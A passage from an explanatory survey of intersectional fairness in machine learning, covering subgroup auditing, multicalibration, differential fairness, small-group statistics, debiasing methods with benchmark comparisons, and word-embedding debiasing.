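Learning theorists call this weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing whenever some rule of the permitted type does clearly better. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always do this, even for rules as simple as "Black and female and over 40". So when there are too many groups to list, no efficient audit is guaranteed to find every violation. In practice, ordinary methods such as logistic regression often succeed at learning problems that are hard in the worst case, and they work as audits on any data where they succeed. An auditor who uses them and finds no violation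 has some evidence of fairness, but not proof.

To train a fair system, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor.

1. The Learner chooses the classifier that makes the fewest errors.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest violation. If it exceeds $\gamma$, the Auditor imposes a penalty for mistreating that group.
3. The Learner chooses a new classifier that minimises errors plus the average of all penalties so far.
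4. The Auditor searches again, this time judging the mixture of all the Learner's classifiers up to that point.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until neither side can gain much.

The bank uses the resulting mixture by drawing one of its classifiers at random for each applicant and following that classifier's decision. One version of the game provably gets close to the most accurate fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds, provided both players can solve the hard learning problems just described.

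For their experiment, Kearns and colleagues used a simpler version of their algorithm, with a weaker guarantee. The task was to predict which of 1,994 American communities had violent crime rates in the top 30%. They protected every group of communities that a weighted sum of 18 features, mostly about race, could separate from the rest. Most runs had stabilized after several thousand rounds. The error was about 12% when they tolerated a violation of 0.025 in false positive rates and about 21% when they tolerated none. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time, so requiring full subgroup fairness halved the model's advantage over that rule. Even the 0.025 tolerance allows a gap of 25 percentage points for a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data. These figures come from the training data, and results for new communities could be worse.

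### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) deals with scores instead of yes-or-no decisions and starts from a weakness of ordinary calibration. Suppose half the members of a group are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default. A bank that gives them all a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for the group, but it has made no effort to identify the reliable borrowers and may deny them all loans.

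Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, within a tolerance $\alpha$, in every sufficiently large group that a chosen type of simple rule can identify. The rule might combine any four features, which need not include a protected attribute. For example, a bank could not give every Black woman a repayment score near zero if half of them repay. If income and job history distinguish the half who repay, the bank must also score that half accurately.

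A correction loop produces such scores:

1. Give everyone a starting score, such as 0.5.
2. Take one of the groups and sort its members by their current score.
3. At each score, compare the score with the share of those members who had the outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, move the members' scores by the difference.
5. Go through all the groups in this way until no violation remains.

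If 40 Black women have a score of 0.6 and 28 of them repaid, the loop raises their score to 0.7. A later correction for women over 50 may make this group's scores inaccurate again, in which case the loop corrects them again. The loop still has to end, because every correction makes the scores more accurate overall. Moving the scores of a share $s$ of the population by $\Delta$ lowers the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities by $s\Delta^2$. If everyone starts at 0.5, that average is at most 0.25. Correcting the scores of 5% of people by 0.1 lowers it by 0.0005, so there can be at most 500 corrections of that size.

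This reasoning assumes that the measured shares are close to the true ones. With only 40 women, 28 repayments could partly be luck, and the loop increases that risk by reusing the same records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control the risk with techniques from data privacy and prove how many records are enough. This number grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the smallest group's share of the population multiplies it by almost three.

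Because the corrections improve accuracy, a bank can run the loop on a model it already has while losing almost no accuracy overall. This is a large advantage over the learner-auditor game, where fairness reduced accuracy. But finding a miscalibrated group is just as hard as the auditor's search in that game. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it too is equivalent to weak agnostic learning.

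Multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy because it doesn't try to equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this choice with an example of two cities. A forecaster gives a daily chance of rain of 80% in one city and 20% in the other, and it rains on 80% of days in the first and 20% in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. The complaint is accurate, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The researchers make the same point about Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that a genetic test should not understate this group's risk to equalise false positives, although it should look for differences within the group instead of relying on ancestry alone.

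The argument is weaker for loans because a lender's past conduct can affect who repays, whereas a forecaster cannot affect whether it rains. If a bank charged Black women higher interest and more of them defaulted as a result, multicalibrated scores would accurately reflect those defaults. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data and that preferential treatment may sometimes be appropriate.

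### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, started from the opposite assumption about the data. In their view, measured differences in merit or risk between groups are often the work of racism, sexism and poverty, so a fair system should not pass them on. Their criterion, differential fairness, limits the ratio between the rates of any two intersectional groups $g$ and $h$:

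$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid g)}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid h)} \le e^{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a fairer system. At $\varepsilon = 0$ all groups have identical rates, and at $\varepsilon = 1.10$ one group can be three times as likely as another to get a loan. The American four-fifths rule corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.2231$, because $e^{-0.2231} = 0.8$. Differential fairness is stricter than that rule because it covers refusals as well as approvals. No finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the gerrymandering bank.

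Foulds and colleagues illustrate the measure with invented university admissions, using numbers adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments.

| Admission rate | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93% | 87% | 88% |
| Race 2 | 73% | 69% | 72% |
| Both races | 78% | 83% | |

Gender A has a higher admission rate than gender B within each race but a lower one overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which the university admits at a lower rate. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that fits the data is 0.23 for gender alone, 0.87 for race alone and 1.51 for the four combinations of race and gender. The last figure comes from the rejection rates, which are 31% for applicants of race 2 and gender B and 7% for those of race 1 and gender A, a ratio of about 4.5.

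The four-group figure is the largest because the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it must lie between them. A limit on the ratios between the smallest groups therefore also applies to larger groups made up of them, such as all women and all men. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor needs to compare only the 1,024 full combinations instead of all 59,048 groups defined by one or more attributes.

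Differential fairness also ignores how large a group is. Foulds and colleagues criticise the size weighting in Kearns and colleagues' measure for discounting minorities. In their example, a system approves 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. If the minority is 30% of the population, its weighted violation is 0.147. If it is 5%, the violation falls to 0.033, although its members are treated no better. The ratio between the two approval rates is eight to one in both cases.

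The criterion is in substance demographic parity for intersecting groups, so it is open to the same objection, that it ignores who is qualified. For people who do not share their view of the data, Foulds and colleagues offer an alternative, which they describe as more politically conservative. It subtracts the $\varepsilon$ of the original data from the $\varepsilon$ of the system to measure only the disparity the system adds. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extended the ratio limit to other criteria, including equal opportunity. Engineers can also build the limit into training.

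### Groups too small to measure

All these criteria need a reliable rate for each group, and the data run out quickly. Spread over 1,024 groups, 10,000 people leave fewer than ten per group on average. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ people is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A rate of 50% measured on 25 people has a margin of about 20 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 people per group, or nearly 400,000 in total even if all the groups are the same size.

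Comparing the best-treated and worst-treated groups makes matters worse, because it picks out the most extreme chance results. Suppose a bank decides each application by tossing a fair coin, and each of 1,024 groups has ten applicants. The chance that all ten applicants in a group are refused is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that all ten are approved is the same. On average, one group will have no approvals and another will have no refusals, so the bank can appear to discriminate completely even though every applicant had the same chance.

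Realistic audits can involve even more groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That count leaves out age, and a critic can always ask why the groups aren't divided further.

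Foulds and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a small constant to each count. Adding one approval and one refusal to a group with ten refusals raises its estimated approval rate from 0 to 1/12. In the coin-tossing bank, the highest approval rate would still be 11 times the lowest. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) goes further and estimates the rates with a statistical model of the data. Kearns and colleagues' size weighting avoids false alarms more thoroughly, but it does so by discounting small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never violate the criterion on its own, however badly the system treats it. None of the 1,024 groups in the example would be large enough to violate it.

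Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any intersectional measure. Its standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly disadvantaged ones. If it expresses an idea such as equality, it should apply that idea without an exception for a few people who face severe discrimination. And it should not reward anyone for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong.

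They argue that size weighting fails the first requirement and probably the last. Suppose a model classifies 85% of people correctly overall but only 15% of a minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted violation is 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the minority until it makes up 20%, the violation rises to 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model would pass before the developer collected the new data and fail afterwards, unless that data improved the model.

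Their own proposal replaces equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should have enough. The auditor chooses a minimum performance $c$, such as 80% accuracy, and calculates a range for each group's accuracy $m$:

$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The optimist's test assumes the model is fair and fails it only if some group's whole range lies below $c$. The pessimist's test assumes the model is unfair and passes it only if every group's whole range lies above $c$. For a group of 25 people with a measured accuracy of 70%, the range is 55% to 85%, so the group passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to 68% to 72%, and the group fails both.

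The optimist's test seems to favor developers with little data, since they are hard to prove wrong. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on 18 standard data sets by training models on growing samples of the worst-off group. Both measures tended to rise as the data grew, because the models improved. This eases the concern about developers who retrain their models, but not about a company that only has to defend a finished one, because more test data then narrows the range and can turn a pass into a fail. The formula is also unreliable for tiny groups. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, the range has no width, and the pessimist's test treats 100% accuracy as certain. Himmelreich and colleagues present the tests as illustrations and say they need adjusting for the number of groups tested.

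Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep equal approval rates as the goal and test whether chance could explain a gap between a group's rate and everyone else's. They use a standard large-sample test if there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference among possible rates, updates on the observed counts and simulates many plausible values of the gap. They report a violation if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero.

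Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how large a group must be for the test to detect discrimination. If a bank refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to show discrimination. It needs eight if the overall refusal rate is 40%, and nine if it is 50%. If the bank refuses 90% of people overall, a group must have at least 35 members to show discrimination, even if the bank refuses all of them. At that rate, 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about one time in 40.

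Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), argues that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. His tests reduce both errors, but like the optimist's test, they presume the system is fair until the data show otherwise. If a bank refuses 90% of all applicants, a group of ten can never prove a disparity, because even ten refusals would not be statistically significant. The plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* faced much the same problem, since she was limited to statistics on Black women, who were too few to prove discrimination.

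### Discrimination specific to an intersection

Even with plenty of data, a gap between Black women and white men does not show that the discrimination is intersectional in Crenshaw's sense, because the gap could be the sum of a penalty for being a woman and a penalty for being Black.

| Approval rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
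| Bank 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Bank 1 takes off 20 points for being a woman and 20 for being Black, while Bank 2 penalises only Black women. Both banks have the same $\varepsilon$ of 1.10 because each refuses Black women three times as often as white men, and no other ratio between groups is larger.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures can separate these cases. They define the interaction between gender and race as

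$$P(\text{Black women}) - P(\text{white women}) - P(\text{Black men}) + P(\text{white men})$$

where each term is the group's approval rate. This is zero for Bank 1 and minus 40 points for Bank 2. They then simulated five sets of 10,000 loan applicants. One had no bias, one had bias by a single attribute, one had separate biases by gender and race that added up, one had only an interaction, and one had both separate biases and an interaction. Because they had built the bias in themselves, they knew what a good measure ought to find.

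Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the loan decisions, including the size-weighted measure and versions of the ratio limit. All four were near zero when there was no bias, higher for the added biases than for the interaction alone, and highest when both were present. When they strengthened either the added biases or the interaction, every measure rose similarly. A high value therefore shows that groups fare differently, but not whether the disadvantage is specific to Black women. They also trained a classifier on each data set, and some measures indicated discrimination in its predictions even when the data had no bias.

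The finding that the measures respond more to added biases is weaker, because it rests on one simulated data set of each type and depends on how strong the simulated bias is in each. In the two hypothetical banks, if the four groups are equally large, the size-weighted violation for Black women is larger in Bank 2 (0.075) than in Bank 1 (0.05). The finding that the measures cannot separate the two causes is much firmer, since it follows from formulas that use only the size of the gaps.

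The definition of purely intersectional discrimination also has a problem, because it requires that gender and race each make no difference on average. With four groups of equal size, this happens only if Black women fare exactly as white men do, as in the gerrymandering table. A bank that penalises only Black women also lowers the average for women and for Black people, so by this definition its discrimination is partly additive. The simulated interaction has the same pattern, because its term applies only to Black women.

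Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that would separate the effect of each attribute from the effect of the combination. A simpler first step is to report the interaction, which anyone can calculate from the four approval rates. However, its margin of error is twice that of a single rate when the groups are the same size and have similar rates. With 25 people in each group and rates near 50%, the margin is about 39 points, so the 40-point interaction at Bank 2 would be close to the smallest an auditor could detect.

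## Debiasing methods for prediction systems and how they perform in tests

Engineers can try to close a gap between groups by changing the training data, the training process or the finished system's outputs. On standard test data, the best methods shrink gaps by roughly a fifth to a third and lower accuracy by less than 2%. Other methods make the gaps wider, and a method that narrows the gap between women and men often widens the gap between racial groups.

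### Reweighing the data

Reweighing leaves the training records unchanged but makes some of them count for more than others. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described the method in 2012. Each record gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group, label})}$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose a data set contains 50 women, 10 of them with a positive label, and 50 men, 30 with a positive label.

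| | Women, positive | Women, negative | Men, positive | Men, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Share if unrelated | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Actual share | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Weight | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Weighted count | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

After weighting, 40% of each sex has a positive label. During training, a mistake about a woman with a positive label counts twice as much as an ordinary one.

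If the model has sex among its features, reweighing sets a lower approval threshold for women than for men, although nobody chooses either one directly. For a woman whose chance of a positive label is $p$, approval is the better choice when $2p > 0.75(1-p)$, or $p$ above 27%. For a man, the condition is $0.67p > 1.5(1-p)$, or $p$ above 69%. Without the weights, both thresholds would be 50%.

The method is meant to produce demographic parity but does not guarantee it. If the features predicted the label perfectly, every $p$ would be 0 or 1, the new thresholds would change no decisions, and the model would still approve 10 women and 30 men.

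### Constrained and adversarial training

Engineers who want a firmer guarantee can write the fairness criterion into the training problem. For demographic parity, the task is to find the classifier $h$ that minimises

$$P(h(X) \ne Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) - P(h(X)=1)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every group } a$$

Each group's approval rate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the overall rate, so two groups' rates can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on debiasing methods, explains this for users who might expect the limit to be $\varepsilon$.

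This problem is hard to solve directly. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal and colleagues turned it into a series of ordinary training problems:

1. Train a classifier without any fairness penalty.
2. Measure each group's approval rate and raise the penalties on the constraints with the largest violations.
3. Convert the penalties into costs for individual decisions. If the classifier approves too few women, approving a woman becomes cheaper and approving a man becomes more expensive.
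4. Train a new classifier on these costs, and repeat.

The final system is a random mixture of these classifiers, as in the learner-auditor game, which applies the same idea to many more groups. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) explains that the mixture helps because its error and approval rates are weighted averages of its members' rates, which makes the problem convex. The search therefore cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The drawback is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions.

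The costs in step 3 move thresholds, much as the weights do in reweighing. If an ordinary mistake has a cost of 1 and the penalty lowers the cost of approving a woman by 0.2, the threshold for women falls from 50% to 40%. Unlike reweighing, the algorithm keeps adjusting the costs until the approval rates meet the constraint. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the method matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and adjusting the outputs, within statistical uncertainty.

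Adversarial debiasing trains two neural networks against each other. The predictor estimates, for example, whether an applicant will repay. The adversary receives the predictor's score and tries to work out the applicant's group from it. The predictor's training minimises

$$L_{\text{predictor}} - \alpha L_{\text{adversary}}$$

where each $L$ measures how badly a network does at its own task. The predictor therefore improves by forecasting repayment well and by making the adversary fail, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. If no adversary could do better than guessing, the scores would contain no information about the group and would satisfy demographic parity. To aim at equalized odds instead, engineers also give the adversary the true outcome, so that the predictor pays only for information about the group that the outcome does not already reveal. Unfortunately, an adversary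 can also fail because it is a poor network or because its training went badly, and then the scores may still differ by group.

### Group-specific thresholds

The simplest method is to give each group its own threshold after the model has produced its scores. Suppose a bank with a single threshold approves 80% of creditworthy men but only 60% of creditworthy women. It can lower the threshold for women, raise the one for men, or do both until the rates match. Hardt and colleagues showed that setting separate thresholds is enough to achieve equal opportunity.

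Equalized odds can also require some random decisions, because moving a threshold moves the true and false positive rates in the same direction. Suppose the score is less accurate for women. The bank's threshold for women gives a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, while its threshold for men gives 80% and 20%. Lowering the men's threshold raises both of their rates, and raising it lowers both, so neither change can match the women's rates. But if the bank decided a randomly chosen third of men's applications by coin toss, the men's rates would be exactly 70% and 30%. This equalises the rates by making decisions about men less accurate. Hardt and colleagues' method looks for the randomisation of this kind with the lowest expected loss.

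The bank also has to know each applicant's group to choose the right threshold. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the method of Hardt and colleagues assumes the true group is known for everyone. With thresholds of 27% for women and 69% for men, a woman with a 50% chance of repaying would be refused a loan if the bank's records listed her as a man. Reweighing, constrained training and adversarial debiasing need group membership only in the training data. This helps a lender that has a research data set with race in it but does not ask its customers for theirs, whether or not the law allows separate thresholds.

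### How the methods compare

In one of the broadest comparisons, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 debiasing methods on five data sets, two on the use of health care and one each on income, reoffending and credit default. Each data set had two protected attributes, usually sex and race. They trained four kinds of model and measured gaps in approval rates, true positive rates, and the average of true and false positive rates. They repeated each test 20 times, each with a different random split into training and test data.

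In tests, debiasing for one attribute worsened the gap for a second attribute in 57.5% of cases on average across methods, and in 88.3% for the worst method. A method with no systematic effect on the second attribute would still worsen its gap about half the time by chance, so the average is less alarming than it looks. It is more telling that the damage was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases on average, and in 69.2% for the worst method.

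Reject option classification, one of the most damaging methods, shows how this happens. When the model's prediction for someone is uncertain, the method gives a favourable decision to a member of the disadvantaged group and an unfavourable one to a member of the advantaged group. If an engineer applies it to sex, white women gain and nonwhite men lose, so the racial gap grows. Chen and colleagues also found less damage where the two attributes were more positively correlated, because people disadvantaged on one then tended to be disadvantaged on the other, and helping one group helped more of the other. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from ten tasks on five data sets, and all of the correlations were close to zero.

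They then debiased for both attributes together and measured the widest gap between any two combinations, such as white men and nonwhite women. The table shows the average changes relative to the original model for seven of the methods. A minus sign in the gap columns is an improvement.

| Method | Cases in which the gap narrowed | Gap in approval rates | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
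| MAAT | 98% | −29% | −29% | −0.4% |
| FairMask | 93% | −22% | −32% | −0.4% |
| Reweighing | 90% | −20% | −23% | −0.2% |
| Equalized odds adjustment of outputs | 85% | −21% | −17% | −1.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 37% | −4% | +58% | 0.0% |
| Meta fair classifier | 28% | +236% | +66% | −9.4% |
| Reject option classification | 7% | +80% | +40% | −6.1% |

MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each protected attribute. FairMask replaces people's recorded protected attributes with values predicted from their other features. Reweighing is much simpler than either and did almost as well. Adjusting a model's outputs, following Hardt and colleagues, was the best choice for someone without access to the training data.

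Accuracy fell only slightly on average, by 2.1% when the methods targeted one attribute and by 2.4% when they targeted two. But accuracy on these data can stay high even when a model misses the rarer outcome. Only 24% of people in the income data earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts that no one does is right 76% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also reported the F1-score, which combines precision with the true positive rate and drops when a model misses the rarer outcome. It fell by 0.8% for one attribute and 1.7% for two.

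Chen and colleagues also compared the 11 methods with a crude baseline, which replaces more and more of a model's predictions with the most common answer. This shrinks the gaps between groups, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gaps. On average, the methods offered a better trade-off between fairness and performance than the baseline in only 52.4% of cases, and in 18.4% they made both worse. Reweighing beat the baseline in 76.9% of cases and improved both fairness and performance in 40%. An engineer who picks a method from a toolkit without testing it on their own data is taking a considerable risk.

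### Newer methods for intersecting groups

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 target combinations of attributes from the start. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, used regularisation, which adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{dependence between predictions and protected attributes}$$

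They measured dependence with distance covariance, which roughly tests whether people who differ more in their protected attributes also tend to differ more in their scores. It detects curved relationships as well as straight ones, and it works with age in years, whereas most methods need people sorted into a few fixed groups.

On the COMPAS data, with sex, ethnicity and age as protected attributes, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2% with one version of the penalty and to 64.6% with another. Lee and colleagues set the strength of the penalty using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between groups and is zero when there is no difference. The divergence fell from 0.188 to about 0.030 with both versions. Some differences remained among the youngest and oldest people, which is unsurprising since the training data contained only 71 people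 over 65. Lee and colleagues concede that their choice of $\lambda$, which determines how much accuracy to give up, was arbitrary.

In *APFEx*, Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025) present an algorithm that searches for the Pareto front, the set of models in which neither fairness nor accuracy can be improved without reducing the other. This avoids fixing the balance between the two in advance. They report "complete bias elimination" on four data sets, with gaps of exactly zero between all combinations of attributes.

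The accuracy figures suggest that the method removed the gaps by making the same prediction for everyone, which would make the models useless. On the income data, accuracy was 76%, about what a model would score by predicting "no" for everyone. On COMPAS, two versions of the method scored 45.78% and a third scored 54.22%. The corresponding figures on a heart disease data set were 42.43% and 57.57%. Each pair adds up to exactly 100%, as it would if some versions predicted "yes" for everyone and another predicted "no" for everyone. The method did better at detecting smiles in 202,599 photographs of celebrities, where it cut gaps of about 20 points to less than 3 and lost only one point of accuracy. However, the attributes in that test were gender and hair colour, and hair colour is not a typical ground of discrimination.

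Mixed-integer optimisation is more exact. It searches for the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as a decision that is either 0 or 1, and given enough time it can prove that no better solution exists. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models under the size-weighted limit on false positive gaps that Kearns and colleagues proposed. One data set had 56 million possible subgroups, too many to constrain one by one, but the algorithm never needed more than 47 constraints. It begins with no fairness constraints, finds a good model, searches for the subgroup that this model treats worst, adds a constraint for that subgroup, and repeats the process with that constraint in place.

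They tested the method on five prediction tasks from a 2018 census survey of California. Accuracy was only modestly lower than an unconstrained model's. On new data, the worst violation was usually less than 1.5 times the limit, so the guarantee held only approximately outside the training set. Their search also found worse-treated subgroups than Kearns and colleagues' algorithm did, so the older algorithm can miss violations of the limit. The method needs a lot of computing time. Each model had up to four hours to train on data from 10,000 people, and the method struggled with anything much more complicated than a weighted sum of features.

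None of this solves the problem of small groups, where a gap may be due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a penalty, called SAFER, that applies essentially only to the part of a gap that exceeds its margin of error. If a subgroup's margin is 20 points, the penalty is close to zero for a 15-point gap and applies to about 10 points of a 30-point gap.

In an experiment on German credit data, with 500 people in the training set and 32 subgroups, almost none of the gaps were statistically significant. An ordinary penalty still applied to these gaps, which were mostly noise. As its strength increased, the model's log loss, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened, rose from about 0.53 to 0.69. Answering "50%" every time also scores 0.69, so the model had lost all of its predictive value. SAFER kept the loss at about 0.53.

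The same paper compared seven methods on five data sets to see which could halve the significant gaps in true positive rates at the lowest log loss. SAFER halved them at the lowest log loss on all five. Adversarial debiasing never halved the gaps, and Agarwal and colleagues' method did so on only two data sets, with log losses of 0.63 and 0.65 against SAFER's 0.45 and 0.52. The comparison favors SAFER, which is designed to reduce this measure of unfairness, while Agarwal and colleagues' method produces yes-or-no decisions rather than the probabilities that log loss is meant to score. SAFER also unavoidably does almost nothing about a real disparity when the subgroup is too small for the disparity to be statistically significant.

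### Levelling down

The thresholds of 27% and 69% in the reweighing example close the gap by approving more women and refusing more men. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to such extra refusals when they help nobody. They use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

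Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 60 of every 100 future cancers among Black patients and 80 among white patients. A method that enforces equal opportunity might bring both figures to 70. For every 100 future cancers in each group, ten more Black patients would get an early warning, as intended, but ten white patients would lose theirs without this helping the Black patients.

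Methods change decisions in both groups because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness criterion. Relabelling a patient with a 45% risk from "low" to "high" raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%. Relabelling a patient with a 20% risk raises it from 20% to 80%. Changing a few borderline cases in both groups therefore reduces accuracy less than changing many clearer cases in one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a calibrated score, changing decisions in both groups preserves the most accuracy. But accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan, whereas doctors consider the missed cancer worse.

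Mittelstadt and colleagues checked two popular toolkits using each toolkit's own introductory examples. In Fairlearn, they ran Agarwal and colleagues' method on the income data with three different criteria. In IBM's AI Fairness 360, they ran reweighing on a credit data set. Every time, the gap narrowed because the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most of the fairness methods they tested on image recognition narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group. A typical results table reports only the size of the gap, so readers would not see that any group's rate had fallen.

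Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these tests show who lost but not whether the loss was avoidable. Some losses are unavoidable. For example, a bank with enough money for 100 loans can approve more women only by approving fewer men. The objection is strongest where one person's benefit takes nothing from anyone else, as with a correct diagnosis, but even for diagnoses it is weaker if a hospital can scan only a fixed number of patients.

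Their remedy is to replace the demand for equality with a minimum. Instead of requiring that true positive rates match, the engineer requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) \ge r \quad \text{for every group } a$$

and looks for the most accurate model that meets this. With $r$ at 80%, the cancer system has to catch 20 more cancers per 100 among Black patients and has no reason to catch fewer among white patients. The cost is more false alarms, mostly among Black patients, who would undergo more unnecessary scans. If 80% produced too many, the hospital could set $r$ at 75%, but then white patients could still do better than Black patients. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself will not accept that as a full solution. Better data on Black patients could raise their rate without the extra false alarms, although no adjustment to an existing model can supply it.

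### What benchmark tests cannot show

All these tests compare a model's decisions with recorded outcomes, which can be biased. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men at a firm are good workers, but managers recorded all 60 of the good men as good and only 40 of the good women. A hiring model that selects 90% of the people recorded as good in each group, and nobody else, selects 54 men and 36 women. It satisfies equal opportunity in the test, but it has selected 90% of the good men and only 60% of the good women. A fairer model that selected all 60 good women would lose accuracy in the test, because 20 of them would be counted as mistakes. Some of the loss of accuracy that researchers attribute to debiasing may therefore come from biased labels.

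The studies also rely on a few old data sets. The income data come from the 1994 American census, and the German credit data cover only 1,000 people. All of the five studies compared above except Němeček and colleagues' used COMPAS, where the label records new arrests, not new crimes. In Chen and colleagues' copy, 45.1% of defendants are recorded as reoffending, a figure inflated by ProPublica's mistake in building its data set. A method that does well on these data sets may not do as well on others.

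A random split of one data set also cannot show what happens when the population changes, because the test and training data come from the same place and time. In the reweighing example, 20% of women and 60% of men had a positive label. If the share for women later rose to 60%, the right weight for every record would be 1. A bank still using the old model would approve women with more than a 27% chance of a positive label, but men only above 69%. This would create a gap between women and men that the data no longer contained.

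## Debiasing language and image models

A language model writes text instead of approving or refusing applicants, so researchers test it for bias by changing one detail, such as the name on a résumé, and checking whether its answer changes. In these tests, telling a model to be unbiased often does little to reduce bias, while editing its internal calculations can nearly close a gap in hiring decisions. Current models favour women in some tasks and men in others, so a correction that always favours the same gender will widen some gaps.

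### Word embeddings

Researchers' first attempts to debias language technology focused on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers). A program calculates the vectors from the words that occur near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so a computer can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors.

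Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this arithmetic to vectors trained on Google News articles and got the analogy in their title. To find where the vectors stored gender, they took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. A single direction, $\vec{g}$, explained most of the variation in the ten differences. The projection of a word's vector $\vec{w}$ onto this direction, $\vec{w} \cdot \vec{g}$, measures how far the word leans towards one gender. Subtracting it gives the corrected vector:

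$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot \vec{g})\,\vec{g}}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot \vec{g})\,\vec{g} \rVert}$$

The denominator only restores the vector's length to 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected words such as "nurse" but not words such as "queen", which refer to gender by definition. They then made both words in each gendered pair equally distant from every neutral word, so that "babysit" was no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

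The computer then generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and ten people judged each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the correction and 6% after it. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of the vectors' quality barely changed.

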